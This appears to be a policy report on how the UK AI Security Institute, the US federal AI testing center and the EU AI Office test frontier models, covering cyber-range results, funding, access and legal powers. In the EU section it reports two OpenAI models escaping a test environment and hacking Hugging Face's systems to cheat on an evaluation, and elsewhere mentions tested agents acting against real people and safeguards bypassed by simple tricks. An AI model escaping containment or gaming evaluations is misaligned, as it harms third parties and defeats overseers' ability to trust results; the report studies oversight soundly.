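AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range. The medians in this table come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

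| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used these figures, but the typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it. Nobody has reported how long a team of human experts would need.

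The success rates are much more precise than those from April. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 74% to 100%, an interval less than half as wide as in April. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range was not easy for every recent model, although AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

AISI was also struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. An attacker who can do this is harder for defenders to prepare for than one who can only reuse known techniques.

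Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated protections but no security team watching for intruders, so the test cannot show whether a model would escape detection or keep its access once somebody noticed. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for models starting outside the network and models starting with a foothold inside it.

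OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. OpenAI said it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted fuller access. But AISI had got around the safeguards of every system in its first trends report, so the results without safeguards are a reasonable guide to what a skilled and persistent attacker might obtain.

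Other conditions probably made the models look weaker. They had no internet access or human guidance, and AISI says they might have done better with larger budgets or better supporting software. AISI also did not test how useful the models would be to human attackers, who may be the more likely threat. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways to break in but also less to search through.

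AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do under these conditions. But the findings don't set a minimum for how often the models would succeed against real companies, because a watchful security team might stop many of the attacks.

Another problem is that the test was solved too soon. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had not expected this until 2027 (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Once a model beats a range every time, the range can show that a successor is faster or cheaper, but not how much harder a network the successor could defeat. AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than the April range. At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. AISI most needs people who can design the next hard test before the next model arrives.

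It is unclear how much the test changed. Constantin reported that AISI examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI's own safety report on the model, published on 17 November, had already put it in the company's highest category of cyber risk. AISI's results supported that rating, and outside confirmation is better than relying on a company's word alone. But OpenAI might have chosen the same rating and safeguards without AISI.

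### The November letter

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter dated 29 November 2026. The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. The directors wrote that this "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They also warned that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

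The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the House of Commons select committees question the prime minister. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he read out the directors' conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, including their statement that they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

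The main caveat therefore reached Parliament, unlike the one about undefended networks, which Kendall and Jarvis left out in April. Downing Street's press release included it only partly. The release used "could" when describing the moment when AI might develop with little or no human involvement, but it left out "highly uncertain" and quoted Burnham saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, is more cautious. It explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that there are reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

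The best-measured part of the directors' case concerned hacking. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). AISI measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, which is probably also the unit missing from the figure Kendall and Jarvis gave in April. Task length grows about 2.8-fold a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five.

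Those numbers are good evidence that models are getting better at hacking, but weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of AI development, which also depends on how much research companies can automate and whether safety methods keep up. The directors had to use judgement to draw a conclusion about loss of control from results on hacking, and it was right to call that conclusion highly uncertain. Burnham also cited a rise in AI-assisted attacks, with more reported in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may have occurred because victims who had just read about AI attacks were more likely to look for signs of one.

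Burnham's main proposal was international. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four principles:

- Developers can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
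- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a review of every department's cyber defences. The government promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

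The bill would place duties on the possible victims of an attack. Burnham asked frontier model developers only to be transparent and to work with AISI. Kendall and Jarvis had also aimed their advice at businesses in April, so stronger warnings from AISI had not yet led the government to compel developers. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown more than fivefold by then.

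Burnham quoted the letter a day after its date, which shows that AISI's assessment reached the prime minister and that he used it in public. It is impossible to tell from one case whether he would have acted differently without it. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and the Budget had already provided the £500 million. A cyberattack had also forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said AI tools had probably helped the attackers. He had been talking to AISI for several days, so the letter may have put on record advice that he had already accepted.

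### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about it in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The White House had reportedly asked AI companies to keep new models from the institute. The institute regained access after 17 days.

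The damage from a 17-day interruption depends on whether a company releases a model during it. Capabilities change little in that time. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows by only about 8% in 17 days. But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days and finished four days before OpenAI published its safety report. The interruption could easily cover an entire test period like this, and AISI would then not see the model until criminals could use it too.

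Britain had invested in staff, computing and test design for three years, but a request from another government was apparently enough to temporarily prevent AISI from using them on the newest models. The episode may have given AISI's testers a reason to avoid antagonising the US government as well as the companies. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

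### Should the law guarantee access?

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. In August 2026, Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government should keep this promise. In his view, the case for regulation relied heavily on hypothetical abilities in 2024, but Mythos had since found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. In a September letter published by the UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The letter followed an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

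The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn AISI into a regulator that licenses frontier developers. Licensing would aim to ensure that models are safe before, during and after development, and the regulator would also prohibit abilities such as unauthorised self-replication. ControlAI says the government has already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

AISI has said that it prefers technical best practice to mandates. In October 2026 it published guidance for developers on gaps in how they train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Its experience with the Zero Energy test supports this preference. Models beat the test the first time AISI used it, so a law that had named it as the standard would have been out of date almost immediately, and guidance is much easier to revise than a law.

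Voluntary cooperation can also give testers more than a law would. AISI says companies give it privileged access to their development approaches and let it support their safety decisions. A company that resented a legal duty might supply only the model, with its safeguards on and no engineer to explain it.

These are good reasons not to write test methods into law, but weaker ones for leaving access to goodwill. Parliament could require developers to give AISI new models before release, with safeguards off, and to provide technical support, while letting AISI decide how to test them. Companies could still volunteer more. AISI also has a self-interested reason for its preference, since it depends on the companies' goodwill and would risk losing it by campaigning for powers over them.

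A legal right might not have prevented the September interruption. British law can penalise a company that does business in Britain, but the company may fear its own government more. The company might also delay a model's British release, which would leave British users without the model while foreign attackers could still use it against them. But the White House had reportedly made only a request, which a company can decline more easily if it has a legal duty to another government. A British duty would offer less protection against a formal American order, so Britain would also need an agreement with Washington.

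Licensing requires much more confidence in the tests than a duty to provide access does. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the duty is a process rule that produces information, whereas refusing a licence is a substantive restriction. Zero Energy shows that two models could take over a particular unmonitored network. That is a strong reason to examine the models more closely, but it does not by itself settle whether a company should be allowed to sell them with safeguards on.

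According to Westminster Brief's account of a House of Lords debate, the government's position in January 2026 was that existing regulators would regulate AI, informed by AISI's findings. This works where a regulator already supervises whoever uses the model. For example, a financial regulator can tell a bank to strengthen its defences, but that does not give AISI access to an unreleased model from a developer in California.

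An institute with legal powers would also need closer supervision than AISI has had. In July, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet AISI, and on 7 September it was still urging de Zoete to arrange the meeting. AISI had confirmed the request only that week. Meanwhile, agents that the institute was testing had acted against real people and organisations.

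## Case study: the US federal AI testing center

AISI can test frontier models but has no legal authority over the American companies that build most of them. The US government has that authority, and in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models. The US testing center had little to do with that decision. The center has a much smaller budget than AISI, it lost its last permanent director in July 2026, and officials have restricted what it publishes.

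### From safety institute to "Super Intelligence"

The center belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency, and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the tasks he gave the center were mostly about security:

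- It writes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry develop voluntary standards.
- It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
- It compares American and foreign systems, and looks for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) in those of adversaries.
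- It works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on tests.
- It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The last task is in tension with the others, because it requires the center to defend the same companies whose models it tests. The word "demonstrable" also settles part of the evidence dilemma in advance, by directing the testers towards dangers that somebody can already show. It leaves unclear how much time they may spend on less certain dangers, such as loss of control.

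In autumn 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, an executive order had required the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The task list on NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

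OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the center since it was called the AI Safety Institute. The center announced more testing with companies in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in the same month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

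These agreements can give testers better access than ordinary customers have. When the center and AISI compared a Chinese model with American ones in July 2026, they ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off. But companies don't have to sign these agreements, and neither companies nor federal agencies have to act on what the testers find.

### What the job would cost

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more tasks. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated the center's funding at about $15 million a year. It estimated that a limited center, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million, and that an "equipped" center, able to carry out every task, would need $84 million.

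The Institute for Progress divided the work into four streams and assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year. That is the top ordinary federal salary in Washington, $195,200, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. The institute then added support staff and 10% for other overheads, plus 10% of the running total for contracts and 8% for computing.

The think tank's summary gives no headcount, but these figures imply one. If staff cost P, overheads raise the sum to 1.1P, and contracts and computing raise it to 1.1 × 1.18 × P, or about 1.3P. A total of $84 million therefore leaves $64.7 million for staff, enough for about 185 people. In the table, the costs of the four workstreams and the total come from the Institute for Progress, and the other figures are reconstructed.

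| Part of the full center | Cost per year | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and other support | $12.7 million | 36 |
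| Other overheads | $6.5 million | – |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million | – |
| Computing | $5.7 million | – |
| Total | $84 million | about 185 |

This rough reconstruction implies one support employee for every four technical ones, whereas the Institute for Progress says it assumed one for every six to ten. With those ratios, the center would have 163 to 173 people and cost $74 million to $79 million, which still fits the institute's phrase "up to $84M". By the same arithmetic, the limited center would have about 57 people, and $15 million would pay for about 33. The estimate of 33 roughly fits Transformer's report that AISI has more than three times the center's staff.

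The Institute for Progress wants the center to grow, and it based its estimate partly on conversations with people at evaluation organisations, who may want the same. It has published its spreadsheet so that others can check the calculations. Its estimate for the full center may still be too low, because it assumes that most tests will run "for many years before needing major updates", freeing the engineers who built them for other work. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, and two models beat it the first time AISI used it. If that is typical, the $24.6 million for developing tests and standards will not shrink much. The computing budget is also small compared with the machines, worth more than £1.5 billion, to which AISI has priority access.

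More funding would not remove the legal limits on pay. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, notes that most federal employees cannot earn more than $250,600 a year even with bonuses, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. The personnel office can allow exceptions to the pay limits for critical posts. AISI had to top up civil service pay, so a larger American center would probably need many such exceptions. People who join the government from an AI company may also have to sell most of their shares in the industry.

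Published figures for the center's existing budget differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer and the Institute for Progress both give $15 million, which Transformer describes as about a sixth of AISI's budget. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, explains the difference. If half of the loan fell in each year, the center had $5 million on top of its $10 million appropriation in 2026.

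Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the president requested $27 million, slightly more than the limited center would cost. The Associated Press was still reporting $10 million on 8 November, more than five weeks into fiscal year 2027, which suggests the increase had not arrived. The loan period had also ended by then. Unless other money replaced it, the center had a third less to spend than in the year when Mythos appeared.

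### Claude Mythos Preview

The Institute for Progress describes an improvised federal response to Mythos Preview in April 2026, after more than a year of warnings that such a model was coming. The White House hastily set up a multi-agency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank heads to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other critical services, still had no access to the model, so its staff could not directly verify what others told them about it.

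The center may have tested Mythos Preview privately, but its list of releases on NIST's website includes no assessment of the model. The list includes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model the center examined in the same month. Britain published its results for Mythos Preview, so an American hospital that wanted a government's assessment could read the British one.

In April the center appointed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Burns would have had a conflict of interest in judging his former employer's model, but the center could have kept him out of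 decisions about Anthropic, much as AISI must do with anyone it hires from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, left in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the departure without explaining it (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head on top of his existing job.

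### The June order

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a new voluntary testing scheme, under which companies may give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before their wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, so 30 would be ample for a similar one, but a company can offer less.

The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. These agencies also decide how capable a model must be before the scheme covers it. The NSA's director decides when the government may share an assessment with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that some officials believed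 the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

Those officials were only partly right. Lutnick had asked the center to lead unclassified evaluations, and the NSA knows far more about how real attackers operate. CISA is a weaker choice. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had also been waiting for access to Mythos.

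Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report on what a model can break into might help attackers choose their tools. But nobody outside the process can check the tests for mistakes or learn how often they catch real problems. Kaur considers that rate essential for deciding how much weight to give a test that finds nothing. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration was withholding even information about the framework itself.

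### What officials stopped the center from publishing

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, which relied on unnamed sources, one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The center was to continue evaluating models internally and sharing its work with other agencies.

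The center resumed some publishing within six weeks. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 23 July it released a joint report with AISI on another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In September it published on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. It has also issued guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks. The Associated Press's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

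The center's releases after June include no assessment of an American model. Such assessments were already rare before then, and the last in the center's list seems to be a joint test with AISI from when both still had "Safety" in their names. The halt mainly removed the prospect that the center would publish on models like Mythos when the public most wanted to know about them. Readers who see only the assessments of Chinese models also get an unbalanced picture of the risks.

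These assessments show what American officials can verify without a company's cooperation. Z.ai lets anyone download GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) found that its overall abilities matched those of an OpenAI model from December 2025, about six months earlier, and that its hacking abilities matched those of an Anthropic model from February. Officials need this kind of information to judge whether export controls on chips are slowing Chinese developers.

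UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model. The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on the simulated network that Mythos Preview had taken over in April. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose. The best models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws.

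One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The testers also ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. But the finding that a Chinese model could sometimes complete the attack still mattered, because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within days. Once a model can be downloaded, its developer can't cut off criminals' access, and users can remove its safeguards.

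Readers can compare the center's assessment of GLM-5.3 with a company's. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product and reported that the same attacks failed against its own protected models. The center's assessment, from twelve days earlier, also rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities highly, which gives readers a reason to take Anthropic's warning about the model seriously. The center has no comparable check of Anthropic's statements about its own models.

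Members of both parties objected to the restrictions. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that the center's reports help other researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. He also supported the NSA's new role and thought the two bodies could work together.

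Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that the center's latest reports no longer covered whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The AI Action Plan had told the center to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". The center's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment supports Khanna's claim, since it covers hacking, biology and safeguards but not propaganda. Officials could reply that "as appropriate" left the choice to them. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the halt and the removal of both directors. He wrote in one place that the White House had reportedly ousted Fall and in another that Fall had resigned, as Axios's sources had also said.

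### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It let the company restore them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order signed ten days before the withdrawal had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

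In this case officials had their own evidence. The center seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. Yet Transformer reports that the tests appear to have had little influence. It says the outcome depended on a struggle between people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The center was only marginally involved in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6.

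This resembles the third kind of failure that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes, in which other priorities override an accurate result. Nobody outside the government can be sure this is what happened, because the center published nothing on the models. Its tests may have justified the withdrawal and later evidence may have justified the reversal, or the tests may have shown no reason for either. Anthropic would also find it hard to contest or correct an assessment it had not seen.

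The episode weakens the argument that AISI mainly lacks legal powers. The US government had the authority to take a frontier model off the market within days and a capable testing team in the same department. It lacked a routine that required decision-makers to read the test results and explain how they had used them. Britain had at least an informal route for getting such results to its prime minister, but used it to give advice rather than orders.

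### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, also reported that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

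Critics fear that political appointees will alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy on such powerful technology. The critics have some grounds for concern, since Cairncross reportedly helped impose the June halt and would now oversee some of the staff whose reports it covered. The administration also prefers light oversight. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact but didn't say how anyone would monitor it.

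Others reply that proximity could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The export-control episode supports the point about influence, because the center's formal independence did not help it much when the important conversations happened elsewhere. AISI also benefits from its close ties to Downing Street.

But AISI publishes many of its results, so when Kendall and Jarvis left a caveat out of their letter, anyone could find it in AISI's report. If a White House official removed a caveat from an unpublished American assessment, only insiders would know. Moving staff to the White House would be less worrying if the center could publish its findings, except for classified details, without asking the officials those staff now report to. The Associated Press figures show no sign of a funding increase by November, although the new arrangement was only weeks old.

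### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or explain their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

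On 2 December, the NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The US government briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

Of the four cases, this was the easiest for officials to verify, because cryptographers can check a mathematical weakness from its details, without access to the model that found it. They do not need to guess how an attacker would use the model or whether it behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Governments have employed cryptographers for decades, and two of them could confirm the finding before the public heard of it.

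The governments still depended on the companies to come forward. The June order offers access to models shortly before release, but these models were unreleased, and a company might keep such a model for its own use indefinitely. Officials also could not tell from a valid disclosure whether the models had found other weaknesses that the companies had overlooked or not reported. To check, they would need access to models inside the companies, with enough time and computing power to run their own search.

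### A law for the center

No statute establishes the center, so a future commerce secretary could rename it again, change its tasks or close it. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill would also change the center's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

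An authorisation permits Congress to spend money, but providing it takes a separate appropriation. Even if the center received the full $20 million, it would have less than the Institute for Progress thinks a limited center needs. By the earlier calculation, the money would pay for about 44 people. Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he would support a higher figure later.

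Support for a permanent center extends beyond Congress. OpenAI has asked for a stronger center. The America First Policy Institute wants a law partly to protect the center's mission from future administrations, which might impose diversity rules on it. Critics of the current administration want a law to protect the center from the White House. Companies might also accept federal testing in exchange for fewer state rules, since a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would combine a permanent center with limits on many state AI laws. That would not make the center a bad idea, and legislators can judge it separately from the limits on state laws.

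The bill would give the center more stability, which might help with recruitment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the bill to let the center do its current work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". It would not require developers to hand over models, and establishing the center in law would not by itself keep a director in office or oblige the White House to read a report. To prevent a repeat of June 2026, Congress would have to add specific duties, such as publishing an unclassified summary of each assessment within a fixed time, or recording how officials used the test results before restricting a model.

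The committee's bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Some legislators have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, which has national security laboratories and supercomputers, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. The broader draft would move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, authorise $100 million, and have it license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to employ a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations.

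## Other institutional designs: the EU AI Office, Asian institutes and joint testing

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a legal right to the kind of access that developers give AISI voluntarily. It can demand documents from the developer of a frontier model, examine the model and order it off the European market. But its AI safety team is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff, and the Office pays outside organisations to do much of its testing. In Singapore, Japan and South Korea, testing is done by research centres and technical agencies that have no power over developers, and the three countries share some of the work through an international network.

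### The powers of the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act covers all general-purpose models, not just frontier ones. It places extra duties on providers whose models may pose "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, which become more severe in turn:

- Article 91 lets the AI Office demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other evidence that a provider is following the rules.
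- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if its scientific advisers raise an alarm. The provider must then give access to the model, including its source code if the office asks for it.
- Article 93 lets it require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In the extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of pursuing the case further. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas European data protection law relies on 27 national authorities. Christoph thinks this fragmentation has slowed enforcement of data protection law.

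The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect a few days earlier, did not change that date. It postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

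The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not say which companies had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

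### Escaped agents and the limits of the law

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Anthropic and Google later described similar incidents. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but lawyers disagreed about whether the EU AI Act covered the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

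The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it was running an exempt laboratory test, and the Commission could answer that the test stopped being one when the agent reached somebody else's servers. If the exemption is broad, the office may also have to wait for the launch to examine a new model, whereas AISI often sees a model beforehand because the developer agrees to it.

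Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal probes that month. Four months is not slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph notes that it opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the rules taking effect, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

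The AI Office also has to contend with the US government, as AISI did when it lost access in September. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission may therefore hesitate to use its legal right to inspect models.

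### Staff, scientists and contractors

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety team range from 36 to just over 40. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

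Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions a total of 160 staff, and the office is close to that number. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts in the 2027 budget, but even if all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have only 110 people. Hiring has been difficult, and at least two people left for AISI in 2025. Transformer also cites a budget of €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million the British institute started with.

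Outside experts fill some of the gap. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the office to a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for evaluating a model. The office can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

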